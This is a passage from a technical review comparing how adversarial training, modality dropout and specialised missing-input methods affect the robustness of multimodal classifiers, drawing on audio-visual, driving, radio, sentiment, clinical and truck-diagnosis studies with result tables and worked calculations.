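The main comparison used 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 activities from Kinetics-Sounds. The adversarial baseline is the multimodal adversarial training that Li, Qu and colleagues had tried on AudioSet. Two other baselines are designed for missing modalities. One, from Ma, Ren and colleagues, trains the model on complete inputs and on each modality alone. The other, UME-MMA, combines single-modality models with adaptation to missing inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks have a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for both inputs together and 1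 for sound alone.

| Training | Clean | No video | No sound | PGD on both | PGD on sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 26.8 | 11.0 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 36.9 |
| Complete and single modalities | 66.7 | 50.2 | 29.9 | 34.5 | not reported |
| UME-MMA | 70.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 31.3 | not reported |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 46.8 | 32.7 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 46.4 |

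Adversarial training added 23.9 points under the attack on both inputs but only 3.2 points without sound and 0.2 without video. UME-MMA added 23.7 points without sound but only 4.5 under attack. One would expect these results if neither guarantee implies the other. The baseline that trains on single modalities fits this pattern less well, because it gained slightly more under attack than without sound.

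The results for sound also show that adversarial training helped much more with attacked input than with missing input. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy on clips with attacked sound from 11.0% to 36.9%, but accuracy on video alone rose only from 23.0% to 26.2%.

The comparison is limited because neither missing-modality baseline is plain random dropout, and UME-MMA's higher clean accuracy suggests that it differs from the ordinary network in more than its handling of missing inputs. The tables also give single scores without showing how much results vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points may not be real, though differences of 20 points probably are.

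Gradient blending adds a separate loss for each modality to keep any one from dominating. It raised accuracy without sound to 43.0%, even though the network never trained on missing inputs. Accuracy was 70.4% on clean clips and 34.4% under the attack on both inputs.

Without adversarial training, CRMT's gains under attack depended heavily on the dataset. On UCF101, which has video frames and motion, its accuracy under PGD was 43.3%, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training and 59.8% for adversarial training. On VGGSound, the figures were 12.4%, 5.6% and 40.9%. Adding adversarial training to CRMT gave 60.2% on UCF101 and 41.4% on VGGSound, barely more than adversarial training alone.

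CRMT also helped little on food photographs paired with text, where the text supplies most of the information. Without the text, accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 7.6%, and without the image it fell from 78.3% to 77.8%.

### Noise in one source or in all of them

A trainer who expects noisy sensors has to choose how many to disturb at once. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, argue that adding noise to every source prepares a model poorly for a fault in one. They propose to minimise the maximum single-source loss:

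$$\max_i\; L\big(y,\, f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \dots, x_M)\big)$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise in source i. The maximum ranges over sources, as in a worst-case defence, but nobody optimises the noise itself against the model.

They analyse a linear case with two sources. The correct answer is

$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3$$

Only the first source contains $z_1$, only the second contains $z_2$, and both contain $z_3$. A model with no error on clean data must use $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in full, but it can divide the shared weight $\beta_3$ between the sources as $g_1 + g_2$. If every coordinate of a source receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

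$$\sigma^2\big(\|\beta_1\|^2 + \|g_1\|^2\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma^2\big(\|\beta_2\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2\big)$$

depending on which source is noisy. Let the squared lengths of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ be 1, 9 and 4. The table gives the error in units of σ².

| Division of the shared weight | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each source | 2 | 10 | 12 |
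| All on source 1 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Training with noise in both sources divides the shared weight equally between them, which gives the lowest error in the last column. Minimizing the maximum single-source loss puts all the shared weight on source 1 and lowers the worst single-source error from 10 to 9. No division can lower it below 9, because only source 2 contains $z_2$.

The same arithmetic applies to a missing source if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one. Replacing source 2 with zeros then removes $\beta_2^\top z_2 + g_2^\top z_3$ from the prediction, and the expected squared error is again 10 or 9. In this simple case, preparing for random noise in one source requires the same weights as preparing for its absence.

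Kim and Ghosh tested the idea on AVOD, the camera and laser detector, with the car images of KITTI. Their training alternated between clean and noisy batches. For each noisy batch, they computed the loss once with noise in the camera image and once with noise in the laser scan, then updated the network on the larger loss. A version that needed less computation alternated between adding noise to the camera image and adding it to the laser scan.

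The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 on the 0-to-255 scale for pixels and 0.15 on the scale of the laser coordinates. The table gives average precision for 3D boxes at two of KITTI's three difficulty levels. The worst-source score is the lower of the two scores with one noisy sensor.

| Training | Clean, easy | Clean, moderate | Worst source, easy | Worst source, moderate |
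|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| Noise in both sensors | 76.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 52.7 |
| Larger single-source loss | 76.3 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
| One sensor at a time, in turn | 77.5 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 57.6 |

Training on the larger single-source loss raised the worst-source score by 24.2 points on easy cases and 20.3 on moderate ones. At both difficulty levels, it scored about 10 points higher than training with noise in both sensors.

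The training preserved clean performance on easy cases but lowered the clean score by 5.6 points on moderate ones. The paper stresses that clean performance was preserved, though a footnote acknowledges a minor loss in exchange for robustness. By the break-even formula used earlier for dropout, the training would give a net benefit on moderate cases only if more than about 22% of scenes had a fault as harmful as the one in the worst-source test.

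### Changing the fusion layer

A different fusion layer gave much of this protection without any training on noise. AVOD normally averages the features of its two sensors, so each camera channel always mixes with the laser channel in the same position. Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a latent ensemble layer, which stacks all the channels and computes each output channel as a learned weighted sum of them, followed by a simple non-linear function. A penalty on the weights' absolute values encourages each sum to use only a few channels, so some features from one sensor can pass through without mixing with the other's.

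With ordinary training, this layer raised the worst-source score from 47.4 to 62.0 on easy cases. On clean inputs, it scored 77.8 on easy cases but 67.7 on moderate ones, again about 5 points below the original detector.

The best training method also changed with the layer. Training with noise in both sensors now gave the highest worst-source score on easy cases, 74.2, compared with 68.2 for training on the larger single-source loss. On moderate cases, the single-source loss still scored higher, 60.4 to 58.3. The linear analysis therefore doesn't reliably predict which loss will work best in a particular network.

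The single-source loss did better against a different fault, in which Kim and Ghosh kept only 16 of the scanner's 64 laser beams or deleted three of every four rows of the image. With the latent ensemble layer, the worst-source score on easy cases was 61.7 after ordinary training, 65.7 after training with both sensors reduced and 73.3 with the single-source loss. They did not remove a sensor entirely, and they did not attack one in these detector experiments.

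### Training on missing and damaged sensors together

Real sensors both fail and degrade, so developers may want to train a model on both faults. Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* for a radio base station that must aim a narrow beam at a moving car. Their network uses camera images, laser scans and the car's satellite-derived position to choose one of 64 beams.

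One version was trained with missing sensors but no damaged ones. Zeros replaced one modality in 15% of its training examples. A harsher variant removed one or two modalities at the same overall rate. Of the mixed version's training examples, 50% had complete inputs, 20% had one missing sensor, 20% had one damaged sensor, and 10% had one missing and one damaged. The damage included blur, fog, blocked patches and lost frames for the camera, sparser laser scans, and positions that drifted or froze.

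Neither kind of training lowered accuracy on complete inputs. The network picked the best beam 48% of the time with neither, 50% when trained with one sensor missing, and 49% with the mixed version. In the speech experiments, modality dropout had worsened results on complete inputs by up to 2.1 points. All the beam networks in this comparison also had a separate loss for each modality, which may have helped them use every sensor.

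The versions trained with missing sensors were more accurate when sensors were missing. But Hosseini and colleagues tested each version only on the kind of fault it was trained on. They didn't test the version trained only with missing sensors on blur or fog, so the study can't show whether modality dropout alone prepares a network for damaged inputs.

The mixed version beat ordinary training under every fault in its test. Its largest gain was 32 percentage points, with the laser scan missing and the camera blurred. It also did better when the damage was harsher than in training, such as a blur filter 40 pixels wide instead of 7, or 70% of the occupied laser cells removed instead of 40%. The kinds of damage were the same as in training, so these results don't show whether the training also helps against new kinds of damage.

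These results come from one block of 100 consecutive samples from a single daytime scene. Neighbouring samples resemble one another, so the block is weaker evidence than 100 independent samples would be. On clean inputs from this block, the network's top three choices included the correct beam 76% of the time, compared with 69% under ordinary training, a difference of only seven samples.

### Noisy text is easier to learn from than missing text

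Training on a mix of missing and noisy inputs may help much more against noise than against missing inputs. In *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) trained five models to judge opinions from text, sound and video. All five relied heavily on text. During training, they set the text features to zero in 15% of examples and added Gaussian noise to them in another 15%. They tested the models with 30% of the text missing or 30% of it noisy.

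The table averages their F1 scores over the five models and gives losses in points.

| Test | CMU-MOSI, ordinary | CMU-MOSI, mixed | CMU-MOSEI, ordinary | CMU-MOSEI, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 83.9 | 83.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Loss with missing text | 11.1 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Loss with noisy text | 9.1 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

Mixed training cut the performance loss from noise by 43% on CMU-MOSI and 87% on CMU-MOSEI, but it cut the loss from missing text by only 12% and 14%. Noisy features still contain information that a model can learn to extract. Missing text is replaced with zeros, which contain no information, and sound and video can replace only part of what the text supplied.

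The way the researchers added noise may exaggerate the difference. They added noise of a fixed size after the text encoder or word embedding, so a network could reduce its effect by learning to produce larger features. Larger features would not help against noise in the original words.

Results also varied between models. On CMU-MOSI, the model BBFN reduced its loss from noise from 8.6 points to 0.2, while MISA didn't improve. Hazarika and colleagues conclude that robustness need not lower performance on clean inputs. This is roughly true on average, but the model MMIM lost 1.4 points on CMU-MOSI and 1.7 on CMU-MOSEI.

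### When a damaged input is worse than none

BEVFusion did worse with heavy fog in its camera images than with no camera at all. If a damaged input does more harm than a missing one, a system should switch that input off. This harm is most likely when the input adds little even when it is clean.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, tested networks that recognise indoor activities from radar, WiFi and RFID tags. COMPASS, one of the two systems, had an accuracy on clean inputs of 44.2% with RFID alone, 91.9% with radar and WiFi, and 90.5% with all three. Such a system loses no accuracy without RFID, but corrupted RFID readings might still cause errors.

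Models can differ in whether partial or complete loss of a modality harms them more. *MuteBench* (2026) compares the loss of whole modalities with that of blocks of data within them, on nine datasets. In one test, models trained on one collection of heart recordings were applied to another, with half the data missing. The table gives the fall in AUC.

| Model | Whole modalities missing | Blocks missing |
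|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| ShaSpec | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.071 | 0.059 |

Missing blocks clearly harmed ShaSpec more than missing modalities did. Missing modalities did more harm to Flex-MoE, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Unlike fog or noise, missing blocks remove data without adding anything false, so they test only one kind of partial damage.

A developer therefore has to test the model with each sensor's input damaged and with it missing. If the model does worse with the damaged input than without it, modality dropout can also help against damage, provided that the developer uses a method such as odd-one-out fusion to detect when to discard the input.

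### How far adversarial training carries over to ordinary damage

Ordinary damage usually changes an input by more than the radius used in adversarial training, although the size of the change alone doesn't determine the harm. For example, the brightness fault in the beam study raises a pixel by 50 levels out of 255, about six times the common radius of 8.

Random noise can lie outside the radius and still do less harm than an attack inside it, because independent errors partly cancel. In the earlier toy model, an attack of 0.03 on each of 1,000 coordinates shifted the total by 30. Noise with standard deviation s typically shifts it by

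$$s\sqrt{1000} \approx 32s$$

The noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.95, over 30 times the attack's radius, to have a typical effect of 30. Increasing brightness by 50/255, or about 0.2, moves every coordinate by the same amount and would shift the total by about 200. In a linear model, resistance to small attacks should therefore help much more against independent noise than against a uniform change such as brightness.

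Adversarial training alone did not make the audio-visual networks more robust to noise. When Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both inputs on Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy was 52.5% with ordinary training and 52.4% with adversarial training. CRMT with adversarial training reached 60.4%, so a network can become more robust to this noise. This is a single comparison on one dataset, and it did not test fog, blur or changes in brightness.

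### Adversarial rewriting without a radius

Some methods called adversarial training have no perturbation radius. The method in *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting* (Tsai, Yen and colleagues, 2025) turns every input into text. A vision-language model describes the image, and a template turns each column of a table into a sentence. A language model then summarises this text and adds its own reasoning, and a separate network makes the prediction.

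The adversarial training uses a language model to damage the text. The instructions may ask the model to add noise, drop information or change the order, and to move the meaning towards the wrong label. The rewriting uses no gradients and has no size limit. The method is closer to realistic data augmentation than to PGD, and it does not guarantee robustness to small perturbations.

Tsai and colleagues compared it with conventional methods on predicting how quickly a pet is adopted (PetFinder), the price of a holiday rental (Airbnb) and whether an advertisement leads to a sale (Avito). Each task has text, images and tabular data. The scores below are averages over tests with different modalities missing.

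| Training | PetFinder accuracy | Airbnb mean squared error | Avito root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.3% | 0.319 | 0.049 |
| Dropout | 31.0% | 0.320 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 33.0% | 0.308 | 0.048 |
| Text conversion alone | 36.2% | 0.309 | 0.047 |
| Text conversion, random rewriting | 37.0% | 0.310 | 0.047 |
| Text conversion, adversarial rewriting | 37.8% | 0.302 | 0.046 |

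Adversarial rewriting beat PGD training by 4.8 points on PetFinder. But converting the inputs to text accounts for 3.2 of those points, random rewriting for 0.8, and making the rewriting adversarial for only 0.8.

PGD training also did slightly better than dropout on all three tasks, which seems to contradict the results on Kinetics-Sounds. However, the paper doesn't state whether its dropout removed whole modalities or single units, and adversarial training could run for up to ten times as many iterations as regular training. The table is therefore poor evidence that PGD training prepares a model for missing modalities better than modality dropout does.

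The researchers also tested noisy images, text with missing words and tables with missing columns. On PetFinder, adversarial rewriting lost 11.3% of the reference accuracy on these damaged inputs, compared with 15.2% for conventional robust training. The researchers did not test any model with a gradient attack.

### Methods and faults side by side

The table summarizes these experiments. Each figure is the change, in percentage points or score points, from the same task without that training. For Kinetics-Sounds, the figures under missing inputs are for sound first, then video.

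| Training and task | Clean | Missing input | Random damage | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, Kinetics-Sounds | +1.3 | +3.2, +0.2 | −0.1 | +23.9 |
| UME-MMA, Kinetics-Sounds | +5.7 | +23.7, +5.3 | not tested | +4.5 |
| Complete and single modalities, Kinetics-Sounds | +2.4 | +6.9, +2.2 | not tested | +7.7 |
| CRMT with adversarial training, Kinetics-Sounds | +11.9 | +39.6, +6.7 | +7.9 | +33.4 |
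| Larger single-source loss, moderate car detection | −5.6 | not tested | +20.3 | not tested |
| Random sensor dropout, beam choice | +1 to +2 | better | not tested | not tested |
| Missing and damaged sensors, beam choice | +1 | better | better | not tested |
| Missing and noisy text, CMU-MOSI | −0.6 | +0.7 | +3.3 | not tested |
| Adversarial rewriting, PetFinder, compared with text conversion alone | not reported | +1.6 | +3.7 | not tested |

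None of these studies trains the same architecture once with random modality dropout and once with norm-bounded adversarial training, then tests both versions on missing, corrupted and attacked inputs. The Kinetics-Sounds comparison comes closest, but it lacks a version trained with plain random modality dropout and has no results for its missing-modality baselines on noisy inputs.

*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) tests modality dropout on every incomplete combination of inputs and on three levels of corruption that none of the models were trained on. Its comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained model.

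## Evidence from clinical and field data

Most tests of missing inputs start from complete data and delete parts at random. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) does this to a medical dataset to imitate real gaps. *MuteBench* also creates its gaps artificially, and uses the same distribution of gaps in development and in the final test. *Lluna* (2026), which proposes another method for missing inputs, notes that its tests leave out natural gaps that depend on the sample.

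Random removal simulates data lost to a loose cable fairly well, but it poorly simulates scans that are missing because a doctor decided the patient didn't need one. That decision depends on how ill the patient looks.

### Absence as a signal

Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023), in *MultiModN*, describe how missing data can mislead a model. Patients with a mild form of a disease may never get advanced imaging, so a model that predicts how the disease will progress can learn to associate a missing scan with mild disease. In a clinic without a scanner, the model would then rate severe cases as mild.

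In hospital records, the pattern of missing data carries information about the patient. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, studied 20,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records. Some patients had all four kinds of data: structured records, a chest X-ray, a radiology report and a discharge summary. Of the patients with all four, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days and 7.1% were admitted to intensive care within 90 days, compared with 13.3% and 3.2% of the others. One likely reason is that doctors order more tests and write more notes for sicker patients.

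The model in that study receives the pattern of available inputs along with their contents. After training, it also computes the average gap between outcome and prediction for each pattern on held-out patients, and adds that gap to later predictions where it is large enough. For readmission, the model reached an AUC of 0.773, compared with 0.741 for the best competing method, though other parts of the model contributed to the gain.

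Such a correction is valid only while the hospital keeps collecting data in the same way. Choi and colleagues point out that a model can itself change how data are collected. If it makes a test look useful, doctors may order the test more often, which changes what a missing result means.

Filling in missing data with estimates can also cause errors. *From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (2025), a review of cancer research, gives the example of frail patients who lack genomic data. A model that fills in their data from patterns in healthier patients may underestimate their risk of death.

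A placeholder can also affect a prediction when the gap is unrelated to the outcome. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* took 307 people with complete data and hid every combination of four costly tests, including amyloid PET scans and spinal fluid tests, which patients often decline. The model predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months, and a Shapley calculation divided the credit for each prediction among the modalities. Between 12% and 23% of the credit went to tests the model had not received, depending on how it handled the gaps. A missingness indicator gave the lowest figure, but no method brought it to zero. A doctor reading such an explanation could see a scan listed as support for the prognosis when the patient never had one.

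### A pattern reversed at test time

Swamy and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns to use missing data as a clue to the class and the pattern of missing data then changes. They trained and tested models to recognise an enlarged heart, using 921 real MIMIC records, each with a chest X-ray, measurements over time, demographic data and notes on a heart ultrasound. Every record was complete, so the researchers created all the gaps themselves. In the training data, they deleted one modality from one class only, at rates of 0%, 10%, 50% and 80%. They then tested the models on complete records and on records with the gaps in the other class instead.

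The study compared two networks that start from the same extracted features. The first joins the features of all four modalities and fills in missing ones with neutral values. The second, MultiModN, keeps a running summary of the patient and updates it with one modality at a time. If a modality is missing, MultiModN skips that update, so no placeholder enters the network.

When 80% of one class had missing data, the padded network's AUC fell to 0.385 on the reversed pattern, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. MultiModN's AUC fell by only about 10%. The two networks did not differ significantly on complete test records. The padded network also failed on a second diagnosis when the pattern was reversed. Control runs in which the gaps were unrelated to the class showed no such collapse.

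A model that looked only at whether the modality was present would get an AUC of 0.90 on test data with the training pattern, because it would separate 80% of one class from the other class and tie on the rest. Reversing the pattern would lower its AUC to 0.10. The padded network's 0.385 lies between 0.10 and the score it would get from the contents alone, so it was using both presence and contents. An ordinary test would miss this fault, because relying on presence raises the score when the test records have the same gaps as the training records.

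MultiModN's smaller loss may have a related cause. The part of the network that processes the affected modality trains only on records that have it. At the 80% rate, those records include all of one class and a fifth of the other, so this part could learn to favour the first class whenever it runs.

The reversal is an extreme case, because a real hospital is unlikely to switch from testing only the sick to testing only the healthy. Gaps that become unrelated to the disease, as in the clinic without a scanner, are more plausible and would do less harm. The test sets were also small, with about 92 records each.

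### What random dropout would do to the false signal

Swamy and colleagues did not train a version with modality dropout, but one can work out its effect on the signal. Let $a$ be the share of a class whose scan is really missing, and let dropout remove each remaining scan with probability q, whatever the class. The network then sees no scan in a share

$$a + (1-a)\,q$$

of that class. The table applies this to the 80% experiment, where $a$ is 0.8 for the affected class and 0 for the other.

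| Drop rate q | No scan, affected class | No scan, other class | Odds from a missing scan | Odds from a present scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | certain | 5 to 1 against |
| 0.2 | 84% | 20% | 4.2 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |
| 0.9 | 98% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |

The odds for or against the affected class assume that the two classes are equally common and that nothing else is known. Dropout quickly weakens the evidence from a missing scan, because the network also sees many patients of the other class without one. It does not change the evidence from a present scan, because it removes the same fraction of scans from both classes, and the remaining scans still come from the other class five times as often as from the affected class.

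Random dropout would therefore probably have made the padded network's failure less severe without removing its cause. Even at high drop rates, the odds would still differ by a factor of more than 5 between a patient with a missing scan and one with a present scan. Dropout might also help by training the network to rely on the other three modalities, an effect the calculation leaves out.

Dropout doesn't weaken the signal from a real gap if the network can tell a dropped scan from one that was never taken. It can do so if the two have different placeholders, or if an indicator marks only the real gaps. Nizam and colleagues write that ShapKO handles real and artificial gaps with "different fixed placeholders". If that means one placeholder for each kind of gap, a real gap stays as informative as it was without dropout.

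A trainer who knows the pattern could cancel it by dropping scans at different rates in the two classes. In the 80% experiment, removing the scan from 80% of the other class would make missing scans equally common in both. This would discard most of the scans, and missing scans would still correlate with severity if doctors also order scans according to severity within a class.

A model that ignores a missing scan will be less accurate if the hospital using it has the same practices as the one that supplied the training data, because the scan's absence is then real evidence. Whether to weaken that signal depends on whether those practices are likely to last. The training records can't show this, although records from other hospitals or later years would help. When people can choose what to submit, like the applicants who withhold test scores, the trainer also has a reason not to let the model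 reward missing inputs.

### Specialised methods and a simple baseline

Elaborate methods for handling missing inputs may have little advantage over leaving those inputs out. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (December 2025) rebuilt 19 multimodal methods and compared them under the same conditions on nine datasets. One of these, Symile-MIMIC, has 10,345 examples from intensive care, with laboratory tests, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). The task is to recognise ten conditions, such as pneumonia and fractures.

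Their baseline encodes each modality separately and combines the results in a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate each part of the input to the others. If a modality is missing, a mask blocks attention to its position, so the transformer uses only the modalities present. The baseline doesn't reconstruct anything and has no extra loss for missing inputs.

Rheude and colleagues compared it with three specialised methods. IMDer reconstructs the missing modality's features with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step. MMP estimates them by projecting from the available inputs. ShaSpec separates what the modalities share from what is specific to each. The table gives AUC on the four medical datasets in the comparison.

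| Method | Symile-MIMIC | MIMIC HAIM | INSPECT | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDer | 0.627 | 0.690 | 0.639 | 0.797 |
| MMP | 0.582 | 0.661 | 0.629 | 0.798 |
| ShaSpec | 0.582 | 0.686 | 0.635 | 0.797 |
| Simple baseline | 0.626 | 0.660 | 0.638 | 0.796 |

No specialised method reliably beat the baseline on Symile-MIMIC at any rate of missing data. IMDer matched the baseline but took 14 times as long to train. The largest lead over the baseline in the table, 0.030 for IMDer on MIMIC HAIM, is not much larger than the standard deviations across folds, which were 0.018 and 0.024.

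However, Symile-MIMIC is a weak test of these methods. With complete data, the X-ray alone scored 0.645, the laboratory tests 0.560 and the ECG 0.496, which is no better than guessing. The laboratory tests and ECG therefore provide little information for reconstructing a missing X-ray, and little information is lost when either of them is missing.

The gaps in Symile-MIMIC were also artificial. Rheude and colleagues chose them at random before training and kept them fixed, whereas modality dropout chooses new ones at every training step. The comparison therefore shows that masking can be enough for a model trained on incomplete data, but it doesn't measure what dropout would add.

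The UK Biobank data have natural gaps. They cover 488,131 people and 23 modalities, from blood tests to hearing tests, and the task is to predict death within ten years. All four methods scored within 0.003 of one another. The gaps also make it harder to judge how useful a single modality is. Predictions from blood protein measurements alone scored 0.759 among people who had those measurements, but 0.543 among everyone, with missing values set to zero.

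### When missing data do no harm

A model can look robust to missing inputs because those inputs were of little use to it. In *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities*, Zanitti, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) predicted survival for patients with two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma (475 patients) and squamous cell carcinoma (446). The inputs were clinical data (such as age, tumour stage and smoking), microscope images of the tumour, gene activity, and DNA methylation, a chemical marking that affects which genes are active.

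Every patient had clinical data, but about 15% lacked methylation data, 8% lacked gene activity data and 3% lacked images. To create harder tests, Zanitti and colleagues randomly removed between 10% and 90% of the remaining non-clinical inputs in both training and testing. They also trained with modality dropout at a rate of 0.3, but never dropped the clinical data.

Performance did not fall steadily as more data went missing, although the researchers had expected it to. They measured it with the concordance index, which is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 when the model ranks all patients correctly by survival. For adenocarcinoma, their model's score stayed between 0.637 and 0.667 and was highest with 50% and 70% of the inputs removed. For squamous cell carcinoma, all three models compared scored close to 0.56 when most inputs were missing.

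Zanitti and colleagues attribute this to the clinical data, which were enough for acceptable predictions on their own. For adenocarcinoma, their model scored higher with clinical data alone (0.669) than with all four inputs (0.651). For the other cancer, adding the other three inputs raised the score only from 0.557 to 0.575. The hardest test removed 90% of those three inputs, which would leave about three quarters of patients with only clinical data if the gaps were independent. It was therefore close to a test with clinical data alone.

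The effect of the drop rate fits the same explanation. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 improved the adenocarcinoma score from 0.658 to 0.673. The researchers suggest that heavy masking taught the model features that don't depend on any one modality. A simpler possibility is that it made the model rely almost entirely on clinical data, since clinical data alone scored 0.669. The standard deviations are around 0.03, so the true effect could be a gain, no change or a decline.

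This makes the study a weak test of robustness to losing useful data. Sometimes removing the clinical data would have made the test harder, but also less like the hospital's data, in which clinical information was never missing.

### Fault diagnosis in heavy trucks

*When More Modalities Hurt* uses workshop data from a major truck manufacturer. The inputs are technicians' written complaints in more than ten languages, sensor readings from the truck's computers, and the fault codes those computers store when a reading crosses a threshold. The task is to decide which of five groups of engine parts is at fault. Matching three databases by vehicle and date reduced about 9,000 complaints to 3,595 complete cases, of which 885 concerned the engine.

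The table gives accuracy over five folds. Always choosing the most common fault would be right 41.5% of the time.

| Inputs | No dropout | Each input dropped with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65.3% | not applicable |
| Text and sensors | 64.4% | not reported |
| Text and fault codes | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| All three | 67.2% | 67.9% |

Joining all three inputs without dropout gained 1.9 points over text alone, and dropout added another 0.7. The best result, 68.8%, is 3.5 points above text alone, but most of that gain comes from the fault codes and only 0.9 points from dropout. Even the full 3.5 points could be due to chance (p = 0.21 over the five folds).

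The paper argues that the benefit of combining inputs comes from particular faults. The model identified 15% of fuel system faults from text alone and 38% from text and fault codes with dropout. There were only 60 such cases, so the number identified rose from about 9 to 23. The paper also reports 37% for text and codes, apparently without dropout. If so, the codes account for nearly all of the improvement. Recall of electronic faults fell by 6 points.

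The paper also finds that the model using only sensors was right in just 47% of all cases. It identified 93% of intake and exhaust faults, the most common class, which is more than text did. These figures imply that it identified only about 14% of the other faults, so it probably chose intake and exhaust for most trucks. The 93% therefore greatly overstates how useful a model would be if it had to rely on the sensors alone.

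Every test case had all three inputs, so the study measures whether dropout improves fusion on complete data. It doesn't test the paper's suggestion that the trained model can work without sensors or codes. About a quarter of the vehicles lacked at least one of the three sources, but the matching excluded them.

The sensor data had real gaps, with more than 80% of the values missing, largely because truck models have different hardware. The network received markers for these gaps and the share of sensor groups that had reported. It could have learned something about the type of truck from the gaps and used that to help identify the fault. This might work well until the manufacturer changes its hardware. Dropping the whole sensor branch at random would not stop the network from relying on the gaps, because the markers are unchanged whenever the branch is active.

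### What ordinary records can't show about attackers

These clinical and workshop studies neither test attacks nor include adversarially trained models. The earlier experiments on adversarially trained car detectors used scenes recorded on real roads, but the researchers altered the pixels and laser points in software. The test of the two-armed robot was physical, but it involved random vision loss and no attacker. These experiments do not show how much adversarial training helps when an attacker has to alter a real object or interfere with a working sensor.

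Developers can use field records to choose which gaps to train for. The records can show which inputs fail together, how often, and whether the gaps are related to the outcome. A benchmark that removes inputs at random cannot show any of this. For example, a hospital or workshop can count the share of cases with a missing input, which is used in the break-even formula for modality dropout.

The same counts are little help in predicting attacks. If a combination of faults appears once in 10,000 records, a trainer may reasonably give it little weight compared with ordinary failures, but an attacker who can cause that combination may do so every time. A model that is accurate on naturally noisy inputs may still fail on noise chosen to mislead it, as the toy model with 1,000 small changes illustrates.

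A model that learns from missing data can even be easier to attack. If it treats a missing scan as a sign of good health, someone who wants a low risk score only has to delete the scan. Adversarial training within a small radius rarely covers such a deletion. Random modality dropout does cover it, but according to the calculation above, it leaves part of the false link between missing scans and good health in place.

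Ordinary records are more useful for measuring a defence's drawbacks than how well it stops attacks. For example, a developer could run odd-one-out fusion on a year of workshop data and count how often it wrongly rejects a working sensor, but would need to test it with deliberate attacks to measure how many it catches.
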